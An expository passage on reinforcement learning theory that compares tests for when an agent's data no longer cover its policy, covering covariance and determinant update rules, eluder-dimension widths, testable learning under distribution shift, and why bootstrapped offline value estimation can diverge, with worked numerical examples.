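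The table compares the three tests for the robot, starting from G_old = diag(100, 2). Each entry is the growth a test measures, and the test triggers an update when that growth exceeds 2.

| New trips | G_new | Determinant | Directional test | Smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 left, 1 right | diag(150, 3) | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 101 left | diag(201, 2) | 2.01 | 2.01 | 1 |
| 3 right | diag(100, 5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

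The smallest eigenvalue does not reflect the 101 left trips, and would not reflect even a million, because it measures only the direction with the least evidence. If the data never cover some combination of features, the smallest eigenvalue stays at λ and that matrix never triggers an update, so the argument that limits how stale the policy can be fails.

But this substitute isn't why the covariance rule switched so often. New data never reduce any eigenvalue, so when the smallest one doubles, the determinant at least doubles. On the same data, an accurate determinant rule would have switched at least as many times.

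Rounding errors could still have caused false alarms. If a computer stores a matrix in single precision, with about seven significant digits, and the largest eigenvalue is a million, errors in the smallest eigenvalue can be around 0.1. If λ is 0.01, the smallest eigenvalue may then appear to double when nothing has happened, or even become negative. The benchmark's rule takes the absolute value of each eigenvalue, which would be unnecessary in exact arithmetic because the eigenvalues of these matrices would all be positive.

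A matrix with 400 features and eigenvalues around 1,000 has a determinant of about 10¹²⁰⁰, far above the double-precision limit of about 10³⁰⁸. To avoid overflow, the agent can store the logarithm of the determinant, add log(1 + φᵀG⁻¹φ) for each observation, and update the policy when the total has grown by log 2. Wang, Zhou and Gu point out that the agent can also update G⁻¹ directly, with the same formula that E3B uses. Repeated updates accumulate small errors, so it makes sense to recompute the inverse from time to time.

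### Features and theory

The features are a more serious problem because random signs of raw pixels depend on the background as much as on anything that matters in the game. Henaff and colleagues found that features from a fixed random network significantly weakened E3B, and random features may weaken this method too.

Appending the action to the state's features also rules out a realistic value function. A linear function of the combined features adds one term for the state to another for the action, so its best action is the same in every state, and it can't represent a task that requires turning left at one junction and right at another. If a robot has tried both turns at one junction but only the left turn at another, the untried right turn also counts as covered, because its feature vector is a linear combination of the other three. The link between covariance and error, which justifies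 the determinant rule, therefore doesn't hold in the benchmark.

Keeping a separate matrix for each time step makes frequent switching more likely, because the number of possible updates grows in proportion to episode length. The proofs require separate matrices because the best weights in a linear MDP can differ between steps. Suppose an agent trains for 3 million steps, in 3,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, with 20 features and λ = 1. If feature vectors have length at most 1, no matrix's smallest eigenvalue can exceed 1 + 3,000/20 = 151, so each can double at most seven times. Switching at each doubling therefore allows up to 7,000 switches across the 1,000 matrices, compared with 3,000 for the fixed interval and about 145,000 under the determinant bound.

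The visit-count rule has a similar weakness. It switches policies the first time the agent visits any state-action pair, and in a large task the agent keeps meeting new pairs. On the sepsis task, it switched almost as often as ordinary training did.

In LSVI-UCB, the data determine the policy, so recomputing it without new data changes nothing. A deep agent, however, replays old data many times, so its network can improve a great deal between doublings. The covariance rule can't detect this improvement, whereas the feature-similarity rule compares the two networks directly.

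Tuning explains part of the feature-similarity rule's lead over the covariance rule. Xu and colleagues searched for similarity thresholds that gave few switches without losing much reward, but they left the covariance rule's growth factor at 2. Raising the factor to 8 would cut the bound on that rule's number of switches to a third. However, the fixed interval also beat the covariance rule on Atari and MuJoCo, without any fine-tuning.

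Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to theory that studies much simpler problems and often ignores constant factors. The comparison with a fixed schedule supports this, since even the bounds for linear MDPs give the determinant rule no clear advantage at ordinary scales. To separate the effect of the theory from that of the features, we would need to run the determinant rule or the directional test on learned features. This is hard because learned features change during training, so the agent would have to recompute its old covariances.

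### Other tests of the rule

Wang, Zhou and Gu tested the determinant rule on a small artificial task with exactly linear features, two states, 1,024 actions and ten steps per episode. Over 2,500 episodes and 50 runs, their agent's average regret stayed close to that of LSVI-UCB, though the gap grew with η. An agent with a fixed schedule of 50 updates caught up only late in training. The comparison may favour the determinant rule, because even at η = 32, the largest setting, the bound would permit 197 updates, compared with the fixed schedule's 50.

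They then disturbed the transitions so that the features were no longer exact. With η = 8, the agent still performed reasonably well when the disturbance could affect up to 40% of the transition probability. The rule can therefore tolerate some error in the linear model, but this disturbance is much milder than replacing good features with random signs of pixels.

Later work has mostly extended the theory instead of repeating the deep-learning benchmark. *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints* (2026) still uses determinant doubling to limit how often an agent changes its action. *A General Framework for Sequential Decision-Making under Adaptivity Constraints* (2023) argues that the determinant doesn't extend to more general problems and replaces it with an update rule that needs no feature map. In one experiment, this rule made the algorithm 20 times faster with similar performance.

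## Tests for predictors that are not linear in the features

The feature covariance limits the growth of a value estimate's error only if that error is linear in the features. Deep agents estimate values with neural networks, whose errors can be nonlinear in the features. Tests for such estimates either measure how much the functions that fit the old data can disagree, or compare more than the features' second moments.

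### Equal covariance, different errors

Suppose a robot's only feature is its position x in a corridor. Its old policy stops at x = 1 and x = −1 equally often. Its new policy stops at x = 0 with probability 3/4, and at x = 2 and x = −2 with probability 1/8 each. Under both policies, the average of x is 0 and the average of x² is 1, so with features (1, x) the feature covariance is the same and the covariance ratio is 1.

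If the true value is 2 + (x² − 1) and the robot's estimate is 2 everywhere, the estimate is exact at both old positions. It is wrong by 1 at x = 0 and by 3 at x = ±2, so its mean squared error under the new policy is 3/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 9 = 3.

We could add x² as a third feature. The covariance would then include the average of x⁴, which rises from 1 to 4, and the DSEC oracle would raise an alarm. But with 100 features, there are about 4.6 million products of up to four, and their covariance matrix would have about 21 trillion entries. We would also have to know in advance which products matter.

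### The width at a single state

Feature products are unnecessary if we search the function class itself. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Correct Optimization and Exploration with Non-linear Policies*, do this in an algorithm called ENIAC. It explores in the same way as PC-PG but replaces the elliptical score with a *width*, the largest disagreement at a state-action pair between two functions that nearly agree on the old data:

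w(s, a) = max [f(s, a) − f′(s, a)], subject to Σ_old (f − f′)² ≤ ε².

The DSEC oracle searches for a similar pair of functions but averages their disagreement over all the new states. For linear functions, the width equals ε√(φᵀG⁻¹φ), where G is the sum of φφᵀ over the old data, so it is proportional to the square root of the elliptical score.

Suppose the function class for the corridor contains 2 + c(x² − 1) for every c from 0 to 1. All these functions agree at the old positions, so the constraint excludes none of them. The width is 0 at x = ±1, 1 at x = 0 and 3 at x = ±2. These widths equal the robot's errors. ENIAC gives a bonus of 1/(1 − γ) wherever the width reaches a threshold β.

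### Why the alarms still end

Without a covariance matrix, there is no determinant to bound the number of alarms, so Feng and colleagues use the *eluder dimension* instead. A state-action pair z is β-dependent on a set of other pairs if any two functions whose squared differences on the set sum to at most β² differ by at most β at z. The eluder dimension at scale β is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some fixed β′ ≥ β, every pair is β′-independent of the earlier ones.

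The eluder dimension limits the number of alarms if the agent adds every pair that triggers one to its data. We sort these pairs into bins as they arrive, putting each into a bin whose contents it doesn't depend on. An alarm means that two functions differ by more than β at the new pair, although their squared differences on all the old data add up to at most ε². If the pair depends on a bin, those squared differences add up to more than β² within that bin. The pair must therefore depend on fewer than ε²/β² bins, so with at least that many bins, there is always one it can go into. No bin can hold more pairs than the eluder dimension. With an eluder dimension of 10, ε = 1 and β = 0.5, four bins are enough, so there are at most 40 alarms.

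ENIAC adds all the pairs that a policy visits at once, so Feng and colleagues extend the argument from single pairs to distributions. They prove that ENIAC finds a policy within ε of the best (here ε is the target accuracy), using a number of samples of order

W⁸ · D² · (log N)² / (ε⁸(1 − γ)⁸),

up to logarithmic factors. D is the eluder dimension, N is the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class, and W is at least 1/(1 − γ) and at least as large as any value in the class. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the factors other than D and log N already come to at least 10²⁴. The theorem also assumes that the class contains the result of a one-step value update applied to any bounded function. If this fails, a more general version adds an error term, like the transfer error in PC-PG's guarantee.

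The eluder dimension is roughly the number of features for linear functions, but it can be enormous for neural networks. In a collection of unit vectors where any two have an inner product of at most 1/2, the neuron max(0, wᵀx − 1/2), with w equal to one of the vectors, outputs 1/2 at that vector and 0 at all the others. Data from the other vectors therefore can't distinguish the neuron from the zero function. The number of such vectors can grow exponentially with the dimension, so the limit on alarms may be useless even for a single neuron.

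### Estimating widths with neural networks

Computing the width can also be hard, because most function classes have no formula for it. In theory, the computation reduces to a series of regression problems. For neural networks, Feng and colleagues use a heuristic in which they make two copies of a network and freeze one. They train the other so that its outputs differ from the frozen copy's on a batch of new state-action pairs but stay close to them on the old data. The final difference between the copies is the estimated width.

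This training may not find the largest possible disagreement, so the estimate can be too low and the test can miss a shift. The bonus also has no fixed scale. It is 0.5 times the estimated width, divided by the largest width in the batch, so the least familiar pair in the batch gets the full 0.5 even if the old data cover it well. The agent can use the bonus to guide exploration, but not to decide when to stop exploring.

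Feng and colleagues tested ENIAC on a version of MountainCar with continuous actions, using ten random seeds and value networks with two, four or six layers. ENIAC performed well at every depth. PC-PG and a control method that kept a policy cover but gave no bonus both did well with two layers but became slower and less reliable with more. Since the control did well with two layers, the two-layer results are little evidence for either bonus. The results with deeper networks are better evidence for ENIAC's width-based bonus, though they come from only one task with two state variables.

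### Deciding when to update without a feature map

The determinant rule for updating a policy also needs a feature map, which a general function class may not have. Kong, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2023), in *Online Sub-Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, replace it with a *sensitivity score*. For a new state-action pair z, this is

max over f₁, f₂ of (f₁(z) − f₂(z))² / (Σ_stored (f₁ − f₂)² + ρ),

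where ρ is a regulariser. The full definition limits the sum in the denominator and caps the score at 1. For linear functions, the score is close to the elliptical score.

The method stores only a small sample of the data. It keeps each new pair with a probability p proportional to its score, up to a maximum of 1, and weights each kept pair by 1/p, so a pair with a 10% chance of being kept counts ten times. With high probability, the weighted sum of squared differences between any two functions on the sample is within a constant factor of the sum on the full data. The agent updates its policy only when the sample changes.

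Kong and colleagues prove that this happens at most about d²H times, ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps per episode and d is the largest of the eluder dimension and two other measures of the problem's complexity. Earlier algorithms of this kind update the policy at least on the order of K times in K episodes. With d = 10 and H = 20, d²H is 2,000, so any saving would begin only after a few thousand episodes. For linear functions, the general bound is larger than the determinant rule's by a factor of d, but a more specialised analysis removes this factor.

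The agent still has to solve small regression problems in every episode to compute the scores, and more of them to compute bonuses as it acts. Random sampling also causes some false alarms, since a familiar pair has a small chance of entering the sample, but a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary update. Kong and colleagues suggest using the method to decide when a deep Q-network should retrain, but this still needs to be tested in experiments.

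### What a shift tester promises

Researchers in supervised learning have developed tests with a different kind of guarantee. In *testable learning with distribution shift* (TDS learning), which Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, introduced, a learner receives labelled examples from a training distribution and unlabelled examples from a test distribution. All the examples are independent. The learner either rejects the test distribution or accepts it and returns a classifier. It must satisfy two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

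- *Soundness:* if the learner accepts, the classifier's error on the test distribution is at most ε, provided that some function in the class labels both distributions perfectly.
- *Completeness:* if the training and test inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts.

Soundness rules out misses, but completeness rules out false alarms only when there is no shift. A learner can therefore satisfy both conditions even if it rejects every real shift, including harmless ones.

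### Matching higher moments

The basic algorithm of Klivans and colleagues compares *moments*, which are averages of products of features. It rejects if any moment up to a chosen degree differs too much between the two sets of inputs. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training labels and classifies each example by the polynomial's sign.

The squared difference between two polynomials of degree k is a polynomial of degree at most 2k. If all moments up to degree 2k match, the mean squared difference is therefore nearly the same on both distributions. In the corridor, the squared difference (x² − 1)² equals x⁴ − 2x² + 1. Its mean depends on the fourth moment, which is why comparing second moments did not detect the shift.

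Most classifiers aren't polynomials, but we can sometimes bound one above and below by two polynomials. These bounds hold everywhere, so they hold on any test distribution. If the mean squared gap between the polynomials is small on the training distribution, and the test distribution has matching moments, the gap is small there too.

The main theorem for this method assumes that polynomials of degree k, with coefficients of size at most B, trap every function in the class with a mean squared gap of at most ε/100. The learner then needs

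C(dᵏ + log(1/δ))/ε² + m

unlabelled test examples, where d is the number of features, C is a constant, and m is the number of examples needed to estimate the moments to within ε/(100B²d⁴ᵏ). If no function labels everything correctly, the error is at most 32λ + ε, where λ is the smallest sum of training and test error that any one function in the class achieves.

For d = 10, k = 2, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the first term is only about 10,000C. But the moments must be accurate to 10⁻¹¹, which takes about 10²² examples if the sampling error shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√m. Klivans and colleagues prove that for monotone functions (which never decrease when an input increases) on uniformly distributed binary inputs, every TDS learner needs at least 2^(0.04d) training or test examples when d is large.

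### Testing the disagreement directly

Matching every moment is often stricter than necessary, because only shifts that affect the chosen classifier matter. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) tests how much the disagreement between the learned classifier f̂ and any other function in the class can grow. The algorithm compares averages of f̂(x) times products of features, known as *Chow parameters*. For classifiers with outputs of ±1, the disagreement between f̂ and f is (1 − E[f̂f])/2, which is linear in f, so the average gap between the trapping polynomials has to be small, but not the average squared gap. This weaker requirement makes some classes much easier to test and reduces the 32λ in the error bound to λ plus the best possible training error.

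Some of their testers must also accept many harmless shifts. For example, a classifier may label an input positive if it lies on the correct side of each of several planes. If the training inputs are Gaussian and neither label is too rare, an accurate classifier can be wrong only near its boundary or far from the origin. The tester checks how many new inputs fall in those places, so the new inputs can all lie well inside one region without causing an alarm, even if their covariance is very different from that of the training inputs.

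Value estimation is a regression problem, and the closest result is in Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*. Their test computes a covariance ratio, as the DSEC oracle does, but creates its features from the data. It draws reference examples z from both distributions and describes each input x by its similarities K(x, z) to them, where K is a *kernel*, a function that measures similarity. Suppose we use K(x, z) = (1 + xz)² in the corridor, with reference positions −1, 0 and 1. Then

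K(x, 1) + K(x, −1) − 4K(x, 0) = 2(x² − 1).

This combination is zero at the old positions and has a mean square of 12 at the new ones, so the ratio is infinite and the test rejects.

The test rejects if the ratio exceeds 1 + ε²/(50AB), where A and B bound the size of the kernel and of the functions. For A = B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 1.0002, far below DMQ's. It is this low because the regression guarantee also covers function classes that never fit the labels exactly, so some error remains however much data is used. For bounded inputs that satisfy a condition on their tails, the method takes polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units. But even with every problem-specific constant set to 1, it needs about 10¹² examples from each distribution for ε = 0.1, ignoring logarithmic factors.

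A learner can also reject individual examples. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that repeatedly looks for a polynomial that is much larger on the test examples than on the training examples, and discards the test examples where it is large. The filter stops when every nonnegative polynomial of the chosen degree has an average on the remaining examples that is at most about R times its training average, with separate checks for the two predicted labels. These polynomials include squared linear functions, so the condition also limits the covariance ratio to about R. In the corridor, (x² − 1)² is zero at every old position and at least 1 at every new one, so the filter could discard all the new examples. If the filter may reject at most 5% of examples that resemble the training data, the guarantee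 allows some errors from the training data to grow 20-fold.

Even without a shift, the usual TDS guarantee is weak when no function fits the labels perfectly. In *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Stavropoulos (2026) points out that if the best function is wrong 5% of the time, λ is 10% and the allowed error is 15% plus ε. A stronger condition, that the classifier disagree with each function on the test data at most about as often as that function is wrong on the training labels, reduces this to 10% plus ε. Stavropoulos shows that the number of examples needed to meet this condition depends mainly on how well the class can fit random labels. Learning linear classifiers on Gaussian inputs takes time at least d^Ω(1/ε) for a broad family of algorithms, so high accuracy still requires a lot of computation.

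### From independent samples to trajectories

All these TDS results concern supervised learning on independent examples, but successive states in an episode are not independent. If a robot stays in each corridor for 50 steps, 10,000 steps contain only about 200 separate visits. One solution is to run a separate test for each step of the episode and use one state per episode in each test, as DMQ does. For a fixed policy, the states in each test are independent, but a 20-step task needs 20 tests, each with a smaller permitted chance of failure.

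If the old data come from several policies, each chosen using earlier results, even states from different episodes are dependent. The proofs would then need bounds that allow for this dependence, like the one by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues for ridge regression. The agent should also collect its test states after choosing the new policy.

TDS learning works best when the same function correctly labels both distributions. The old policy's Q-function meets this condition if the goal is to estimate its values in the new states, and observed returns provide noisy but unbiased labels for it. If the labels are instead bootstrapped from estimates at later steps, a test at one step can't guarantee accuracy unless those estimates are accurate.

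Many of the efficient algorithms also assume that the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian, but an agent's visited states rarely do. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that without some such assumption, TDS learning of even linear classifiers is at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory that most researchers believe is intractable.

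Finally, if completeness covered only identical distributions, a tester could reject nearly every policy update. *Tolerant* testers, which the paper on iterative Chow filtering also provides, must accept when the two distributions are close. If two policies choose differently at most 1% of the time in any state, their distributions over ten-step episodes differ by at most 10% in *total variation*, the largest difference in the probability of any event. A tolerant tester could therefore accept a series of small policy changes, but the agent would need fresh reference data as the changes added up.

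## Offline value estimation: when the covariance looks good and the estimate fails

An agent that fits its estimates to observed returns, as in DMQ, has to run the policy it is evaluating, which is often impossible. For example, a hospital considering a new treatment policy may only have records of patients it treated under older ones. *Offline* reinforcement learning works with a fixed dataset like this, and *off-policy evaluation* uses the dataset to estimate how well a given *target policy* would do. The records may contain few or no complete episodes of the target policy, so the usual methods estimate its returns from single steps by bootstrapping. This weakens the covariance tests, because the covariance ratio only limits how much an error can grow between the old states and the new ones, and with bootstrapping the error in the old states may already be large.

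### Fitted Q-iteration

The standard method, *fitted Q-iteration*, uses a dataset of transitions, each with a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. It starts with an estimate of zero everywhere and then repeats two steps.

- It gives each transition a target, r + γQ̂(s′, π(s′)). This is the recorded reward plus the discounted current estimate for the next state and the action that the target policy π would choose there.
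- It fits new weights to these targets by ridge regression on the features φ(s, a).

The method can evaluate a policy that nobody has run because it takes the next action from the target policy, not from the records. The first round includes one reward, the second includes two, and so on. With γ = 0.99, it takes about 300 rounds to include 95% of the total weight that the return places on present and future rewards. Deep Q-learning on stored data works similarly, with a neural network in place of the linear function.

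Each round also passes on the errors of the round before. If the weights are wrong by e, the targets are wrong by γφ(s′, π(s′))ᵀe, and the regression fits these errors along with everything else. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, derive an exact formula for the result, which amounts to

e_new = γL e_old + fresh error, where L = Σ⁻¹ · (average of φ(s, a)φ(s′, π(s′))ᵀ).

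Σ is the feature covariance of the data, including a small ridge term. The fresh error comes from random noise and the ridge penalty. Repeated multiplication by γL either shrinks an error toward zero or makes it grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

The error doesn't have to grow exponentially. Fu and colleagues quote a classical result that if every fit is within δ of its targets in every state, the final error is at most δ/(1 − γ), or 100δ for γ = 0.99. But regression only controls the fit in the recorded states, so it doesn't guarantee that condition.

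### A weight that doubles

Fu and colleagues also adapt a very small example of exponential growth from a textbook by Sutton and Barto. State 1 has the single feature 1 and leads to state 2, which has the feature 2. All rewards are 0, so the true weight is 0. The data contain only the transition from state 1 to state 2.

If the current weight is w, the estimate for state 2 is 2w and the target for state 1 is 2γw. State 1 has feature 1, so the new weight is 2γw. The weight shrinks if γ is below 0.5 and grows if it is above 0.5. For γ = 0.9, a weight of 0.01 becomes about 3.6 after ten rounds and about 1,275 after twenty. The regression fits its targets perfectly in every round, and more copies of the same transition would not change the weights.

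A covariance ratio explains where the growth starts, but it compares different states from the earlier ratio. The *next-state ratio* C is the largest factor, over all directions, by which the feature covariance of the pairs (s′, π(s′)) exceeds that of the recorded pairs (s, a). In the example, C = 2²/1² = 4.

Now follow the mean squared error through one round. In the next states it is at most C times as large as in the recorded ones. Discounting multiplies it by γ². The regression can't increase it, because a least-squares fit never has a larger mean square than its targets. Each round therefore multiplies the inherited error by at most γ²C, and the errors fade if

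C < 1/γ².

For C = 4 this means γ < 0.5, and the weight in the example starts to grow at γ = 0.5. The limit on C is 1.23 for γ = 0.9 and about 1.02 for γ = 0.99. An agent that fits observed returns can tolerate much higher covariance ratios (the threshold in one version of DMQ is 8) because the error grows only once, from the old states to the new, while with bootstrapping it can grow again in every round.

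The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a test based on it can give false alarms. Fu and colleagues point out that data from state 2 can prevent the divergence. Suppose half the data are transitions from state 1 to state 2 and the other half are transitions from state 2 back to itself. The covariance is 2.5 for the data and 4 for the next states, so C = 1.6, and each round multiplies the weight by 1.2γ. For γ = 0.8, C exceeds the limit of 1.56, but the weight shrinks by 4% per round, so the test gives a false alarm. For γ = 0.9, the alarm is correct because the weight grows by 8% per round. If state 2 leads back to state 1 instead, the next states have the same covariance as the data, and the errors fade for every γ below 1.

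A limit of 1.02 is also hard to check. Suppose the features are Gaussian and the recorded and next states are independent draws from the same distribution. The true ratio is 1, but the largest ratio in a sample exceeds 1 by chance. According to a standard formula for random matrices, it stays below 1.02 only with at least about 20,000 transitions per feature, or two million for 100 features.

Too little data can also cause real divergence. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues simulated 100 features with γ = 0.99, drawing the features of current and next states independently from the same Gaussian distribution. They chose rewards that made the values exactly linear in the features. With 100 or 200 transitions, the average error over 100 repetitions grew exponentially, though much more slowly with 200. With unlimited data, the covariances of the current and next features would be equal and the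 errors would vanish, but with 200 transitions the ratio in the sample is about 14. A test therefore has to use the same sample covariances as the regression, even if the true distributions are known to match.

### A hundred states and a trillion samples

In the two-state example, the algorithm causes the failure, since we could have solved w = 2γw directly to get w = 0. But *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proves that no algorithm can solve some problems without an enormous dataset.

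They assume that the Q-function of every policy is exactly linear in the features and that the data cover all feature directions equally. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so the eigenvalues of the d × d covariance matrix sum to at most 1 and the smallest can't exceed 1/d. In their data, every eigenvalue equals 1/d. If episodes had only one step, ordinary regression on such data would give accurate values for any new distribution of states. For episodes of H steps, they prove that any algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate the target policy's value to within a constant error with probability 0.9.

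In this example, d = 8 and H = 20. Each step has four ordinary states and a hub. In an ordinary state, the first action leads to the next step's hub, and the second leads to the next step's ordinary state with the same number. From a hub, both actions lead to the next hub. Each of the eight pairs of an ordinary state and an action has its own feature, and the dataset contains all eight pairs equally often. The hub's feature vector is (½, ½, ½, ½, 0, 0, 0, 0), where the first four features belong to the first action. The dataset includes many transitions into a hub but none out of one.

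Because the values are linear, the hub's value is half the sum of the four first-action values. Before the last step, ordinary states give no reward, so each of these four values equals the next hub's value, and the hub values double with each step back from the end. At the last step, the reward in an ordinary state is 1 or −1 at random, with mean r₀. The last hub therefore has value 2r₀, the one before it 4r₀, and the first hub, where the episode starts, 2²⁰r₀.

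If r₀ is 0, the target policy has value 0. If r₀ is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, the policy has value 1. To tell these cases apart, the agent has to distinguish a fair coin from one biased by about one part in a million, which takes on the order of 4²⁰ flips, or a trillion, even though the problem has only 100 states.

Fitted Q-iteration fails here because all four ordinary states lead to the same hub, so the error in the hub's estimated value carries over to all four of their estimates. The linear function adds up these errors when it estimates the value of the hub one step earlier, so the error doubles with each step back. Without a ridge penalty, the estimate would be correct on average, but its variance would be exponential in H.

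An agent that could run a single episode could easily tell the two cases apart, because the first hub gives a reward of 0.5 in one and 0 in the other. The difficulty comes from combining bootstrapping with a fixed dataset. Wang, Foster and Kakade note that a polynomial number of samples is enough when the agent can collect returns.

The usual covariance ratio hardly helps to detect the problem. The target policy visits only hubs, so the ratio is 8 at each step. The ratio would also be 8 for a policy that always visited the same ordinary pair, even though the data determine that pair's immediate reward well. Du and colleagues' oracle needs a threshold of at least d, and it would not flag a shift at any threshold above 8.

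The next-state ratio is more informative. It is at least 4 at every step after the first. The guarantee that Wang, Foster and Kakade give for least-squares evaluation contains the product of these ratios over all steps. Over twenty steps, that product is about 2.7 if each ratio is 1.05 and about a trillion if each is 4.

Finding a good policy is difficult for the same reason. Suppose the agent first chooses between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and entering the chain of hubs. To choose well, it has to know whether the chain is worth 0 or 1. A second construction has random transitions and exact rewards, so knowing the rewards perfectly doesn't solve the problem either.

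### Near-perfect coverage and no information

Discounted problems have a simpler example, with only one feature. State A has the feature γ, gives no reward and leads to state B. State B has the feature 1, and the agent stays there forever, receiving the same unknown reward at every step. If B has value v, A has value γv, so the values are linear in the feature, with weight v. But if the data contain only transitions from A to B, they are consistent with every possible v.

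For γ = 0.99, the two features are 0.99 and 1, and the next-state ratio is 1/0.99², or about 1.02. This is exactly the limit for fitted Q-iteration, which multiplies the weight by γ · (1/γ) = 1, so it never corrects an error. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, v can be anything from −100 to 100. A detector with a threshold of 1.1 would miss this. The oracle's guarantee doesn't apply because it requires a small error in the old states, and here the value of A is as uncertain as the value of B.

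Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett (2021), in *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study a family of problems that includes this kind of failure. The smallest eigenvalue of their data covariance is q/d, where d is the number of features and q ranges from γ² to 1. At q = γ², even infinite data aren't enough to estimate the value, a result they credit to earlier work. With γ = 0.99, the smallest eigenvalue in that case is only about 2% below the best possible. At q = 1, where coverage is perfect, the required number of samples is finite but exponential in d whenever dγ² > 1.

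The perfect-coverage case again uses hubs arranged in levels. A discounted problem has one set of weights for all steps, so each level needs its own features, and the number of features limits the number of levels. With three features per level and γ = 0.99, the hub values grow by a factor of 0.99 · √3 ≈ 1.71 from each level to the next. Sixty features allow 20 levels, and the number of samples needed is proportional to 1.71⁴⁰, or about two billion. The next-state ratio is 4, far above the limit of 1.02, so a test of this ratio would detect the problem even though the data covariance looks perfect.

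Chen and colleagues also prove that if the next-state ratio is below 1/γ² and the data cover the starting state, a number of samples polynomial in d and 1/ε is enough for an error of at most ε. Good coverage alone can guarantee a ratio that low only when there are very few features. Since no feature vector is longer than 1, a smallest eigenvalue above γ² would be enough, but the smallest eigenvalue can't exceed 1/d. Two features would therefore require γ below about 0.71, and γ = 0.99 would allow only one feature.

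*Bellman completeness* is another condition that prevents this failure. It requires that for any Q̂ linear in the features, the expected value of r + γQ̂(s′, π(s′)) is also linear in the features. The regression can then reproduce each update exactly, given enough well-spread data. Averaging over next states can't increase the largest error, and discounting reduces it, so the errors shrink with each update regardless of the next-state ratio.

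The function class in the two-state example isn't complete. If state 2 leads back to itself, the update gives 2γw in both states, but every function in the class is twice as large in state 2 as in state 1. Giving each state its own feature would make the class complete, and the data would then contain nothing in the direction of state 2, so any coverage test would raise an alarm.

### Coverage under predicted features

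*LSTDQ* is a method that avoids repeated rounds. It looks directly for weights that the next round would leave unchanged, by solving Aθ = b with

A = average of φ(s, a)(φ(s, a) − γφ(s′, a′))ᵀ and b = average of φ(s, a)r,

where a′ is the target policy's action in s′. In the two-state example, A = 1 − 2γ and b = 0, so LSTDQ finds the correct weight of 0 unless γ is exactly 0.5. For γ = 0.9 a next-state ratio of 4 makes fitted Q-iteration diverge but does LSTDQ no harm.

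What kind of coverage does LSTDQ need? Many earlier analyses used the smallest singular value of A, but this number changes if an engineer merely rescales the features, and it doesn't depend on where episodes start. Amortila, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, replace it with the *feature-dynamics coverage*

C_φ = (1 − γ)² φ₀ᵀ A⁻¹ Σ A⁻ᵀ φ₀.

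Here φ₀ is the average feature vector at the start of an episode under the target policy. They prove that with n independent transitions the error in the estimated return is at most of order

V_max/(1 − γ) · √(C_φ log(1/δ)/n)

with probability 1 − δ, plus terms that shrink faster as n grows. V_max is the largest possible return. The result assumes that the target policy's Q-function is linear and that Σ and A are invertible, but it doesn't need completeness.

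The formula looks unfamiliar, but it contains an elliptical score. Let B be the matrix that best predicts the next feature vector from the current one in the data. Starting from φ₀, we can apply B again and again to get a sequence of predicted feature vectors, and then average the sequence with weights (1 − γ)γᵗ. If μ is this average, then

C_φ = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ,

provided that the predictions don't grow too fast for the sum to converge. Covariance alone describes which directions the data cover. The matrix B adds information about how bootstrapping carries errors from one direction to another.

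In the two-state example, the only transition in the data doubles the feature, so B = 2 and the predicted features are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. For γ = 0.4, their weighted average is 0.6/(1 − 0.8) = 3 and C_φ is 9. If state 2 leads back to itself, the true features are 1, 2, 2, 2 and so on, with a weighted average of 1.4 and a score of about 2. Raising γ to 0.49 hardly changes the true score but raises C_φ to 650. C_φ is the relevant score because the errors depend on the predicted features.

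The same calculation works for the chain with 100 states. The real feature vectors always have length 1, but the predicted ones double in length at every step. By the last step, the elliptical score is about two trillion, consistent with the number of samples that the lower bound requires. In the example with states A and B, the matrix A is zero and the measure is infinite, so it detects a failure that does not show up in the covariance ratio of 1.02.

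Several older measures of coverage turn out to be special cases.

- If every state-action pair has its own feature, C_φ is the average over the data of the squared ratio between the target policy's visitation probability and that of the data.
- If an engineer merges similar states into groups, C_φ is the same average for the smaller model whose states are the groups.
- If the features are Bellman complete, the predictions are exact and C_φ is the elliptical score of the target policy's true average feature vector.
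- In *minimax weight learning*, which reweights recorded rewards instead of fitting values, C_φ is the mean square of the ideal weights.

C_φ can also be small when the covariances differ a lot. Suppose one linear combination of the features is constant, the sum of predictions converges, and the recorded, next and starting pairs all have the same average feature vector. Then C_φ is at most 1, however widely the features spread around that average. If the goal were only to estimate the average return, a large covariance ratio would then be a false alarm.

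The most useful result for a detector is a second bound that uses the sample versions of A and Σ instead of the true ones. It has no additional terms, but log(1/δ) becomes d + log(1/δ). An agent could compute this version of C_φ before trusting an estimate, because it requires recorded transitions, the target policy and the starting distribution, but no rewards. It would still not detect errors that arise because the features can't represent the true values. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't suggest a threshold for an alarm.

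### More data, worse estimates

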